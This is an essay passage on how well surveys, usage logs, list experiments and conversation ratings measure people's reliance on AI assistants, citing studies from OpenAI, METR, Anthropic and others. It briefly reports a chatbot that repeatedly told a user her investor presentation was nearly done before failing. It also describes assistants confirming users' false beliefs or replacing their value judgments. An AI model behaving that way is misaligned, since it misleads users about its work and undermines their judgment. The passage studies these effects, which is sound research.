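OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two studies that could link people's survey answers to their ChatGPT activity. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, a short pop-up survey that received 4,076 responses. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", people who had been among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. The rest came from randomly selected users of the voice mode.

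Power users and ordinary users gave broadly similar answers, despite the large difference in their logged use. Power users were slightly more likely to say that a change in ChatGPT's voice or personality would upset them, but ordinary users agreed slightly more that they could rely on ChatGPT for useful or knowledge-seeking tasks. Many respondents probably read "rely on" as "count on", so that item may have measured trust more than reliance. The sample was also selective, because the survey pop-up appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on mobile devices.

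Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the second study, a 28-day trial, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants received a ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished.

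Participants completed two scales relevant to dependence. The researchers used the ADS-9, a scale of affective dependence, to measure distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The second was the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, the 11-item instrument modeled on gaming disorder. After the first week, participants averaged 1.45 on the ADS-9 and 1.20 on the second scale. The lowest possible score on both was 1.

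Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial with higher scores on both scales, even after the researchers controlled for scores at the end of week one. The regression coefficients for daily time were 0.10 for emotional dependence and 0.04 for problematic use. These coefficients depend on the units of measurement, so they aren't directly comparable with correlations such as 0.25. Phang and colleagues do report a correlation for a related outcome, a decline in socializing with longer use (−0.22, or about 5 percent of the variance).

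It is less clear whether the relation holds only for the heaviest users. Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten equal groups by total time and found statistically significant increases in both scores in the highest groups. Each group had only about 98 people, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average change of 0.28 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a smaller rise among moderate users. The regression used everyone's data, but a few very heavy users can produce an upward slope on their own. Refitting it without the top tenth would help distinguish a gradual increase from one that begins at high use.

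Even the heaviest users in this trial were light users compared with Nora. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the highest individual average was 27.7 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about someone who keeps an assistant open all day at work.

The relation between time spent with ChatGPT and dependence scores also does not show that more time caused the higher scores. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to stay. People may have used ChatGPT more because they were becoming attached to it. There was no group without a chatbot, and dependence was first measured after a week of use, so any change during that week is missing. The studies' main advantage is that the figures for time came from ChatGPT's records, so heavy users misremembering how long they spent could not have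 produced the relation.

### How recall errors shrink a correlation

Most researchers have no access to platform records and have to use estimates. Suppose that reported use correlates at 0.33 with logged use, as in McKinley and colleagues' public sample, and that logged use correlates at 0.30 with some harm, such as a fall in unassisted performance. If the errors in people's estimates are unrelated to the harm, the correlation between reported use and harm is the product of the two:

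0.33 × 0.30 = 0.099, or about 0.10

A person's estimate of her use combines her actual use with error unrelated to the harm, and this error weakens the measured relation between use and harm. Statisticians call this attenuation. The loss is larger in terms of variance explained, which falls from 9 percent to 1 percent.

Attenuation makes real correlations easy to miss. Researchers need about 85 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but nearly 800 for a correlation of 0.10. A team that surveyed 200 students and found no significant correlation might conclude that heavy use is harmless when the result was due to poor measurement of use.

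If researchers know how well reports match logs, they can reverse the calculation and divide 0.10 by 0.33 to recover 0.30. This correction is valid only if the errors are unrelated to the harm. If a survey found a correlation of 0.25, the corrected value would be 0.25 / 0.33, or 0.76. That is implausibly high for a correlation between time spent and any psychological problem, and would suggest that the errors are related to the harm.

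### How a shared questionnaire can raise it

When the same person reports both use and harm in one sitting, the errors in the two answers are likely to be related, a problem psychologists call common-method bias. A student who has been worrying about AI may remember her use as heavier than it was and also agree that it has damaged her concentration. Another student may favor the high end of every answer scale. Question order could matter too, since someone who has just answered twenty items about losing control may give a higher estimate of her use than if she had been asked about use first.

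The size of the effect follows from the same reasoning. Call the part of reported use that logged use can't account for the recall error, and let *e* be its correlation with the harm score. The correlation between reported use and harm is then:

0.33 × 0.30 + √(1 − 0.33²) × *e* = 0.10 + 0.94 × *e*

| Recall error's correlation with the harm score (*e*) | From actual use | From recall error | Correlation in the survey |
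|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

In the last row, the survey correlation is close to the true 0.30, but about two-thirds of it is due to error, which would produce a correlation of 0.19 even if use and harm were unrelated. The first row could occur if people in difficulty underreported their use out of shame, which would hide a real relation.

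Nobody has measured *e* for AI assistants, but research on other media suggests it is often not zero. Parry and colleagues cite several studies in which the accuracy of people's estimates depended on how much they used the technology, and one in which it depended on their well-being. They think the errors are probably systematic but say this needs more research.

Some earlier findings are hard to interpret because they rely on self-reported use. Chen and colleagues, for example, correlated their dependence subscores with students' own estimates of how often they used conversational AI. Attenuation may have lowered those correlations, and common-method bias may have raised them. Without logs, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

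A large sample doesn't correct errors in self-reports. HealthDay's *Greater Generative AI Use Tied to More Depressive Symptoms* (2026) describes a survey of 20,847 American adults in which people who used AI more had modestly more depressive symptoms. The respondents reported both their use and their symptoms. In a simple random sample of that size, a correlation of 0.014 would be statistically significant, so even a slight error common to both reports could produce a significant result. The finding may well be correct, but the sample size doesn't rule out shared error as the explanation.

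Repeating the survey helps only in part. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) uses self-reports of both frequency of use and AI dependence from three survey waves. Researchers can use such data to test whether use in one wave predicts dependence in the next, which they can't do with a single survey. But a person who exaggerates in the first wave will probably exaggerate in the third. Replacing the respondent's estimate of use with a usage log is a better solution because mood and answering style can't distort the log.

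### What the logs leave out

Logs also have errors. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults. Pew notes that participants registered their personal devices, so the data may not include browsing on work computers, and that the study did not cover apps or pages behind a login. Most of Nora's use is at work, so a similar panel could record her as hardly using AI.

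People can also use several accounts and several assistants. Fang and colleagues logged only the accounts they had created for the trial. Before the trial, 47 percent of participants used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, and 35 percent used other assistants more than a few times a week. Anyone who continued to do so used AI more than the logs recorded.

Shared devices and accounts cause the opposite error. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied ChatGPT use through households' browsing on home devices. The household is a sensible unit for questions about the household economy, but a family computer's browsing record may combine a parent's tax questions with a teenager's homework. If three colleagues share an account and one of them donates its history, researchers will attribute everyone's prompts to the donor.

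Even a complete log needs interpretation to show how many minutes someone spent using an assistant. In the trial, voice conversations had a measurable length, but text conversations were only a series of messages, so the researchers used the same rule to estimate both. For each message, they counted the time until the next one if it came within a minute, and 15 seconds otherwise. Suppose Nora sends messages at 10:00:00, 10:00:40 and 10:05:00. The rule gives 40 + 15 + 15 = 70 seconds, although she may have spent the whole five minutes reading a reply and writing the next question. When Phang and colleagues tested the rule on voice conversations, whose true length they knew, the estimates were roughly right but tended to be too low.

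Other logs overstate use. Parry and colleagues warn that some tracking tools record background activity as active use, so a chatbot left open in a browser tab could add hours. They add that people may change their behavior when they know they are being recorded. They still expect logs to be more reliable and less biased than self-reports. That is a reasonable default for measuring use on a tracked device, but not for measuring the total use of someone who works mostly on an untracked device.

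### Who agrees to share their data

Researchers outside AI companies usually need volunteers to hand over their records, and few people do. Voncken recruited through a company intranet and Instagram posts that reached roughly 2,000 people. Ninety-three started the survey, 80 completed it, 51 opened the donation page, and 24 uploaded a file, despite the chance of winning a voucher. About two-thirds of the survey sample were men, and about two-thirds were aged 18 to 35.

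Consent looks much higher in the Pew study, where 992 of 1,102 active panel members (90 percent) agreed to share their individual browsing data in 2025. But these people had already joined a panel that tracks browsing, and most of those who disliked the idea had declined long before, so this rate is weak evidence about the general public.

Selection bias matters most if people's decision to donate their chat histories is related to what researchers want to measure. Nora might share a history full of briefings but refuse if it also contained her questions about her sister. Lena, who talks to a chatbot late into the night, has more reason to refuse than Ravi does. A sample of donors could then include too few heavy users with problems, and researchers would underestimate the relation between use and dependence. The bias could also go the other way if people who are worried about their use volunteer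 in the hope of learning about it.

To find out, researchers could give everyone the questionnaire first and compare the answers of donors and non-donors. They would need to know which respondents donated, but not which history belonged to which questionnaire. If donors had lower dependence scores than non-donors, researchers could give more weight to the donors who resembled the people who refused. Weighting would not help if nobody like Lena donated.

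People can also consult their logs without sharing them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) asked participants to look over the past month of their chat history and then estimate how many messages they had sent per day. This should reduce memory errors, and the conversations stay private, but it depends on participants actually looking. The highest answer was also "More than 20", which could put a heavy user in the same category as someone who sent a third as many messages. Researchers could fix this by adding higher categories.

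### Time spent is not reliance

Even a perfect record of the time Nora spent with AI assistants would not measure her reliance on them. On Monday she might argue with an assistant for two hours about a cost estimate, reject everything it suggests and write the paragraph herself. On Tuesday she might paste in a consultation document, copy the summary into a briefing and close the window after 40 seconds. The log would show 180 times as much use on Monday, even though she relied on the output only on Tuesday.

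Message counts have the same problem. A long series of prompts can mean that Nora is checking and correcting the assistant, or that she can't get started without it. She can also hand over an entire task in one short prompt. Researchers can learn more by classifying the conversations' content, but the chat history usually ends before the most important step, when Nora decides what to do with the answer. They would need the finished briefing as well as the log to see what she did with it.

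The correlation between reported and logged use does not measure how well people can report reliance. A user could misjudge how many minutes she spends with an assistant but accurately report that she seldom uses a summary without reading the original. She could also know exactly how many messages she sent without knowing how many of the assistant's mistakes she passed on.

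## Shame and limited self-knowledge as sources of misreporting

Suppose Nora's employer sends out a survey with the item "I sometimes pass on AI summaries without checking them", and Nora answers "never", although she sometimes does. She may remember passing on an unchecked summary and prefer not to mention it. Or she may sincerely believe that she checks them all, because she glances at each one and thinks of that as checking. The employer sees the same answer either way. A credible promise of anonymity might change her answer if she is concealing something, but it won't if she has misjudged her own behavior.

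### Concealment depends on the audience

Students have reason to hide AI use, since it may break a rule or make them look incapable. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of shame and guilt in computing education, interviewed 19 students about their AI use. It used peer interviewers because the researchers expected students to hold back in front of faculty or graduate students.

It also matters whether people are asked in an anonymous survey or an interview. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of the students surveyed anonymously admitted to cheating with AI-generated code, but only one of the 15 who could have been interviewed agreed. The study concludes that students are not shy about admitting this in anonymous surveys. That conclusion is too strong, because the survey could not count students who had cheated and denied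 it. Some students may also have declined the interview just to save time.

Another survey, reported in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026), included the item "I intend to conceal my use of AI tools in coursework". Anyone who agrees with it is telling researchers that they plan to hide their AI use from a lecturer, so a student can conceal AI use in one setting and report it in another. The students Hossain and Nawmi interviewed, who described uncritical use only in the past tense, were talking to an interviewer who knew their scores.

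### Asking students about their peers

In *Underreporting of AI use*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago looked for concealment by asking 338 students about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60 percent said they used AI themselves, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90 percent. Psychologists call this method indirect questioning. A student who would be embarrassed to admit to using AI can say that her friends use it without revealing her own use. Every respondent is also somebody else's peer, so the two figures should be about the same if everyone answered both questions accurately.

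The 30-point gap could arise because students hide their own use, because they overestimate other people's, or both. The two figures still set limits on the true rate, given two assumptions. If nobody falsely claims to use AI, at least 60 percent of students use it. If students don't underestimate their peers on average, at most 90 percent do. The amount of concealment depends on where the truth lies in that range:

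| True share of students who use AI | Users who denied it | Overestimate of peers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 30 points |
| 75% | 15 of every 75, or one in five | 15 points |
| 90% | 30 of every 90, or one in three | None |

Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90 percent. In Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), he concedes that the researchers had no record of students' use, but says he sees ChatGPT open on laptops when he walks through his classroom. Students see those screens too, which is one reason they might overestimate how many of their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, notes that students also tend to overestimate how many of their peers drink heavily or take drugs.

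To find out which explanation was right, Ling and colleagues described the gap to other undergraduates and asked what had caused it. Most cited shame and worries about seeming incompetent. The Hechinger Report gives the sample size as 98 and quotes one respondent with the opposite explanation, that a small group of heavy users makes everyone else assume most students are like them. An article from the University of Chicago treats the follow-up as confirmation that social desirability bias explains the gap. But these students were guessing why other people had answered as they did. Their guesses are good evidence that students associate AI use with shame, but weaker evidence that shame caused the 30-point gap.

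The Hechinger Report describes the 90 percent as the share of respondents who believed that the average student uses AI, and Imas says on the podcast that students answered for a representative friend. If 60 percent of students used AI and everybody knew it, every respondent could say that the average student uses AI, because most do, without lying or misjudging their peers. On this reading, the 90 percent figure doesn't estimate how many students use AI, and it can't serve as an upper limit.

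Ling and colleagues also asked how often people used AI, which avoids this problem. The median answer for peers was four to five days a week, while the most common answer people gave for themselves was zero to one day. A median and a most common answer aren't strictly comparable, but a difference that large probably reflects a real disagreement between the two sets of answers, though it could still come from either source.

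A survey at a liberal arts college found almost no gap between students' own reported use of generative AI and their estimates of their peers' use. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), 474 students estimated on average that 64.5 percent of their peers regularly used it for schoolwork, and 62.0 percent reported at least occasional use themselves. The figure for students' own use included occasional and nonacademic use, so matching questions might have revealed a larger gap. Still, these students gave a percentage for their peers, and the result suggests that the size of the Chicago gap depends partly on the wording or the campus.

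### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people report something embarrassing about themselves without revealing it to anyone. Suppose Nora's employer has 400 staff and wants to know how many have sent out an AI summary without reading the original document. It randomly gives half of them three harmless statements:

- "I cycled to work this week."
- "I have worked here for more than five years."
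- "I had a meeting this morning."

The other half get the same three plus a fourth, "I have sent out an AI summary without reading the original." Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. Say the average is 1.40 in the first group and 1.65 in the second. Because the employer assigned people at random, both groups should agree with about the same number of harmless statements, so the difference must come from the fourth:

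1.65 − 1.40 = 0.25, or 25 percent of staff

If Nora is in the second group and answers "2", the employer can't tell whether she has sent out an unread summary or has only agreed with two harmless statements, that she cycled to work and that she has worked there for six years. This makes it safe for her to answer honestly, but it also means that the method can't give her an individual score. Her answer would reveal whether she had sent out an unread summary only if it were 0 or 4. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none.

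The list experiment gives a much less precise estimate than a direct question. If answers in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error on the 25 percent is about 18 points either way, compared with about 4 points if all 400 people were asked directly. The employer would need about 6,900 staff for the list experiment to match the precision of the direct question. It would also have to assume that people count honestly and that the sensitive statement doesn't change their answers to the others. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, warn that methods for reducing the bias can fail by confusing people or by making a topic seem more sensitive. For example, an employee asked to count statements may wonder why her employer is being so careful.

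### Two list experiments about AI

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. When asked directly, 9.6 percent admitted to having cheated on assignments or tests with ChatGPT, while a list experiment put the share at 23.7 percent. The university could expel repeat offenders, so concealment is a plausible explanation for the gap.

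The 14-point difference is uncertain, with a margin of error running from almost zero to 28 points. Estimates for smaller groups can be very noisy. Nguyen and Goto estimate that about 33 percent of female students in the later years had cheated, 43 points more than among those in the first two years. That implies a rate of about minus 10 percent for the newer students, which is impossible. The students also seem to have been open about their plans, perhaps because the university could not punish them for intentions. The share who intended to cheat with ChatGPT in the future was 22.5 percent when asked directly and 21.6 percent in the list experiment.

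A larger experiment found little concealment. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,500 people who take part in paid studies on Prolific. About 11 percent said directly that they had used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a study, and the list experiment gave 14 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Each person in the list experiment answered two lists, one of which contained the statement about AI use, which made the estimate more precise than Nguyen and Goto's.

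Sehgal and colleagues also had records of what people did. A separate group of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, had donated their chat histories and their records of completed studies. A classifier found that 68 percent of them had used ChatGPT for help on at least one study. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because only about 63 percent of the people surveyed used ChatGPT that often. But suppose that weekly users in the survey behaved like the donors, and that nobody else ever used AI on a study:

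0.63 × 0.68 = 0.43, or 43 percent

That is three times the estimate from the list experiment, and far above the 19 percent at the top of its margin of error. Part of the discrepancy may come from errors in the records, since a worker counted as a user after a single flagged submission and the classifier sometimes disagreed with a human reader. But forgetting is probably important. The donors' records covered an average of about 1,750 submissions each, and only 13.5 percent of donors had used ChatGPT on 2 percent or more of their submissions. Someone who asked ChatGPT about one question two years and a thousand studies ago could sincerely say she had never used it, and a list experiment can't detect use that the respondent doesn't remember.

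Other methods use chance to hide each person's answer. In one, respondents toss a coin in private, say "yes" if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails. If 70 percent say yes, about 50 points come from the coin, and the estimated true rate is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 40 percent. This also gives a rate for the group but no individual scores. Imas notes on the Chicago Booth Review podcast that such methods work less well when people don't want to admit something to themselves. Nora could use the coin to hide her answer from her employer, but she would still have to recognize what she did to report it accurately.

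### When AI use earns approval

Imas expects social desirability bias to reverse at companies that encourage AI, where employees may overstate their use instead of understating it. This is a plausible inference, but Ling and colleagues surveyed only students, so their data don't test it. If Nora's department rewards staff for adopting AI, she has a reason to count every spelling correction as AI use.

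One questionnaire can contain both kinds of bias. Nora might exaggerate how often she uses the assistant, because her manager likes that, and understate how often she forwards its work unread, because her manager wouldn't. She would then look like a frequent and careful user. If many of her colleagues did the same, the employer would conclude that heavy users check more than light users, even if the opposite were true. Comparing employees with students would be even harder, because students might understate how often they use the assistant while employees overstate it.

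Even if everyone understated their dependence, researchers could not correct individual scores without knowing how much each person understated it. Adding one point to every score would work only if everyone had understated by one point. Lena, who misses shifts because of a chatbot, probably has more to hide than Ravi, who uses an assistant all day with his employer's approval. If she understates her dependence more than he does, their scores will look alike.

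### Guessing one's own score

Some misreporting persists even when people have a reason to be accurate. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants with AI had to ask ChatGPT at least one question about each problem. Afterward, everyone guessed how many they had answered correctly:

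| Group | Average guess | Average score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 16.5 | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI (207 people) | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

In the second study, the researchers promised a bonus for accurate guesses. If people had been boasting in the first study, the bonus should have reduced the overestimate. The overestimate was no smaller, so people seem to have believed their guesses, although the £0.50 bonus may have been too small to make anyone think harder.

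People with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by almost exactly as much as people without it. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that AI made anyone worse at judging themselves, at least by this measure, but using AI didn't correct the error people already made. This is still a problem for self-reports, because Nora may sincerely believe that her AI-assisted work is better than it is.

The source of the error may have been different with AI. People in the first study thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems, but it averaged 13.7. Someone who overrates ChatGPT's score by four points and mostly adopts its answers will overrate her own score by about as much. Confidence ratings were little help in spotting mistakes, since they averaged 82 out of 100 when people were right and 77 when they were wrong.

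When the same 246 people were asked how they had used ChatGPT, 145 gave answers that the researchers classified as showing a high level of trust, such as copying in the questions and accepting the output without further inquiry. They averaged 13.0 correct answers but thought they had 16.8. So they freely reported uncritical use but didn't know how many errors they had accepted. A questionnaire about copying and pasting would have measured this group's reliance better than one about accepting errors.

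People sometimes underestimate their abilities, though. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, their predictions were slightly too low, by 0.5 points in a group that had used AI and 0.9 in a group that had not. The differences among the experiment's five groups were small enough to be due to chance. Researchers therefore can't assume that AI users overestimate their abilities and subtract a fixed amount from their self-ratings.

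### Feeling faster while working more slowly

Experienced professionals can also be wrong about their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, with 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for years. The researchers randomly assigned each of 246 real tasks to either allow or prohibit AI use. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

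The developers could have made this mistake even if they remembered correctly how long every task took. They recorded their own times, and the researchers calculated the slowdown from them. To know whether AI had helped, a developer also needed to know how long the same task would have taken without it, which nobody can observe. Suppose a task takes 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it. If the developer thinks it would have taken 149, she will conclude that AI cut the time by 20 percent.

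The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but their impression would have been wrong even if there had been no effect. The developers had little to gain from exaggerating, and they had made the same mistake in their forecasts, so sincere misjudgment is the more likely explanation.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported early results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 percent less, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers kept tasks they didn't want to do without AI out of the study, which probably made the benefit look too small. A developer who says "AI makes me 20 percent faster" might have been badly wrong in early 2025 and about right a year later. Because the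 accuracy of the answer depends on the tools as well as the person, a correction calculated in one year may not work in the next.

The developers' refusal to work without AI could be a sign of dependence, or just a reasonable preference for a faster tool. Either way, it was behavior that METR could observe without asking the developers whether they felt dependent.

### Do people know when they accept bad advice?

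*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) compared students' self-reports with their actual overreliance, which test scores and working speed don't measure. Fifty computing students solved 14 programming problems with recommendations from a chatbot. Six of the recommendations contained deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong loop condition or a missing parenthesis, and the researchers counted how many of the six each student followed. The students then rated themselves on four items about whether they had accepted suggestions without understanding them, questioned them, adopted them immediately out of habit, or checked them against their own knowledge.

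Self-rated and measured overreliance correlated at 0.355, sharing about 13 percent of their variance. Pitts and colleagues interpret this as partial self-awareness, which seems fair, but the correlation is too weak for judging individuals. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 62 percent of students would fall on the same side of the average for both, compared with 50 percent if the measures were unrelated. With only 50 students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.58.

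Two features of the study may have lowered the correlation. Six recommendations give only a rough measure of a student's tendency to follow bad advice, and the four items ask how students treated the recommendations, while the behavioral measure depends on whether they caught the mistakes. A student who read every line but missed a wrong loop condition would correctly report that she had checked, yet still count as overreliant. Otherwise, the conditions were unusually good for self-report, because students answered about specific problems they had just worked on.

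Students' opinions of the chatbot seem to have tracked their overreliance about as well as their self-ratings did. Trust in the chatbot after the task correlated at 0.441 with following bad recommendations, and satisfaction correlated at 0.348. The sample is too small to show whether any of these measures is better than the others. Students who followed more of the bad recommendations tended to be more satisfied with the help, probably because they hadn't noticed what was wrong with it.

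Participants' worries about AI before the task did not correlate significantly with overreliance. The scale for these worries covered becoming too dependent on AI, blindly trusting it and learning less because of it. However, in a sample of 50, only correlations above about 0.28 would have been significant. If Nora says she worries about relying on her assistant too much, her worry may deserve attention, but her employer shouldn't treat it as a measurement of what she does, and can learn even less from a lack of worry.

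### Reports of one's own declining judgment

People in surveys also say that AI has changed how they think. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) collected 936 examples of tasks that 319 people had done with generative AI at work. For each example, people said whether they had thought critically and how much effort it had taken compared with working without AI. In most examples, they reported that it took less effort. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

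Respondents can assess their effort better than the quality of their judgment, and they had a real task in mind, so their reports are believable as descriptions of how the work felt. The size of the reduction in effort is less certain because, like METR's developers, they had to compare the task with a version they had not done. Less effort also doesn't imply less ability. Nora may think less about a routine summary because she is saving her attention for a disputed estimate, and she may still be able to do both as well as ever.

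Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and reported that frequent AI use was associated with weaker critical thinking, with a correlation of −0.68. The measure of critical thinking relied largely on what people said about their own habits, such as how often they evaluated their sources. Someone who rarely evaluates sources could believe that she does it often, and someone who has started to notice her lapses might rate herself lower than before.

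The correlation of −0.68 is also suspiciously strong. In McKinley and colleagues' study of browsing histories, reported AI use correlated with logged use at only 0.33. If Gerlich's respondents were no more accurate, and their errors were unrelated to their answers about critical thinking, the correlation between their actual use and those answers would be −0.68 / 0.33, or about −2.1. No correlation can be below −1. Either Gerlich's respondents reported their use far more accurately, or common-method bias accounts for part of the −0.68. Even a perfectly measured correlation would not show whether AI use weakened people's thinking or people who already disliked evaluating sources used AI more.

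People asked whether their judgment has declined have to use that same judgment to answer. Someone who no longer notices weak arguments may not realize they are missing them. They may also approve of a conversation in which the assistant did their judging for them. The people whose judgment has declined most could therefore report the least decline, while a careful user reports a decline after catching themselves accepting one bad figure.

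Such reports can still be useful. If Nora says she no longer tries to form her own view before opening the assistant, she is describing something she can observe, which gives a researcher reason to look more closely. If she truthfully reports that this upsets her, that is evidence of distress, whether or not her skills have declined.

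## Felt autonomy compared with conversation records

Nora could be wrong about her own judgment, but her autonomy may be easier for her to report. Psychologists often define autonomy partly as a feeling of acting by one's own choice, and Nora knows better than anyone whether she has that feeling. Many people who use AI every day tell researchers that it has made them more able to run their own lives. Other researchers have found conversation records in which users hand over personal decisions to the AI and then rate the conversation highly.

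### What autonomy questionnaires measure

Self-determination theory, a theory of human motivation, treats autonomy as a basic psychological need, along with competence and closeness to other people. Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues (2020), in *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)*, describe autonomy as a sense of volition and psychological freedom. The scale has eight items for each need. Four of the autonomy items are about satisfaction, such as "I feel that my decisions reflect what I truly want", and four are about frustration, meaning pressure or acting against one's will. They are scored separately because a person can lack one without having the other. For example, a bored pupil may feel little volition in a lesson without feeling forced into anything.

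The scale's developers cut 42 items to 24 using data from Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, and found evidence that people in all four countries understood the items the same way. Satisfaction was mainly related to life satisfaction and vitality, and frustration to depressive symptoms. These results are good evidence that the scores matter for well-being, but they don't show that people with high scores judge or act independently, and the theory doesn't require them to. Nora could hand every difficult email to her assistant and still score high, if that is how she wants to work. She could also score low for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as her manager or her mortgage.

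Martela and Ryan (2024) tested single-item measures of each psychological need in three surveys of about 330 to 350 people. The single items performed almost as well as longer scales, so researchers could use them after every conversation with an assistant. But the single items and the longer scales are both self-reports, so they miss the same things.

Researchers who study AI usually adapt older items, with mixed results. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), which compares human and AI tutors, uses six items on how far an instructor supports students' autonomy, with "instructor" changed to "tutor". This works because the items are still about the tutor's behavior. *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) includes the autonomy item "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the curriculum I undertake". The instructions mentioned the AI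 tool, but a student could easily answer based on how many optional courses the department offers.

Items about a specific task are easier to interpret. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) used three items on AI-assisted writing, with an alpha of 0.82. One was "I had full control over the writing content", and another was about whether the text matched the writer's intention and plan. A writer whose plan changed to fit the AI's suggestions could still sincerely agree with both.

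*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) defines the sense of agency as a feeling of control over one's actions and their outcomes. Participants' ratings of agency and control correlated at 0.83 to 0.95, depending on the analysis, so asking about both added little. People do seem to distinguish control from satisfaction. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 153 chatbot users rated their satisfaction at 4.22 on average but their control at only 3.33, and the two ratings correlated at just 0.32.

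### Daily users who feel more capable

Interviews let people explain what they mean by control or agency. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore in spring and summer 2025. Google's Jigsaw unit led the study, and nearly all the participants were recruited because they used a chatbot every day. They recorded short videos about their AI use, then gave two-hour interviews at home or work.

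Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, which the researchers define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world. Participants felt better at completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing their emotions and dealing with other people. Fewer felt better able to deal with institutions, though one father said AI had helped him judge the clinicians treating his autistic son.

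These feelings could persist after serious failures. A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to build an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, and still felt that AI had taken her from 60 percent of her potential to more than 80 percent.

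Some participants pointed to results outsiders could check. Charmaine, in Singapore, said AI had improved her communication at work and brought her more respect and higher pay. She knows what she earns, but like METR's software developers, she can't observe what would have happened without AI.

Interviewees also described worries that a single rating of agency would hide. Travis was relieved that AI helped him with data analysis, but had recently caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". If he rated AI's overall effect on his agency, the gain and the loss might cancel out.

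The sample probably overrepresents people with good experiences, since someone who felt diminished by AI and gave it up would not be a daily user. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may be gains in confidence without new skills. They interviewed four participants in each country together with a friend or relative, partly to find differences between what people said and what others saw. This check is useful, but a friend or relative rarely sees the participant's conversations with AI.

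### Rating 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the largest study of such conversations. It covers a random sample of about 1.5 million from one week of consumer use of Claude in December 2025. The researchers looked for three ways in which an assistant could disempower someone. If Nora asked about the difficult message from her sister, they would be:

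- Reality distortion: the assistant confirms Nora's guess that her sister is manipulating her, and she comes to believe something false.
- Value judgment distortion: she adopts the assistant's verdict on what she owes her sister in place of her own.
- Action distortion: she sends a reply written by the assistant that doesn't express what she wants to say.

A small Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then followed written guidelines to rate the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgments, asking the assistant's opinion now and then counts as mild, while writing "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts as severe. The model also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI, dependency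 on it, and treatment of it as an authority.

Anthropic published the approximate rates in a summary of the study:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
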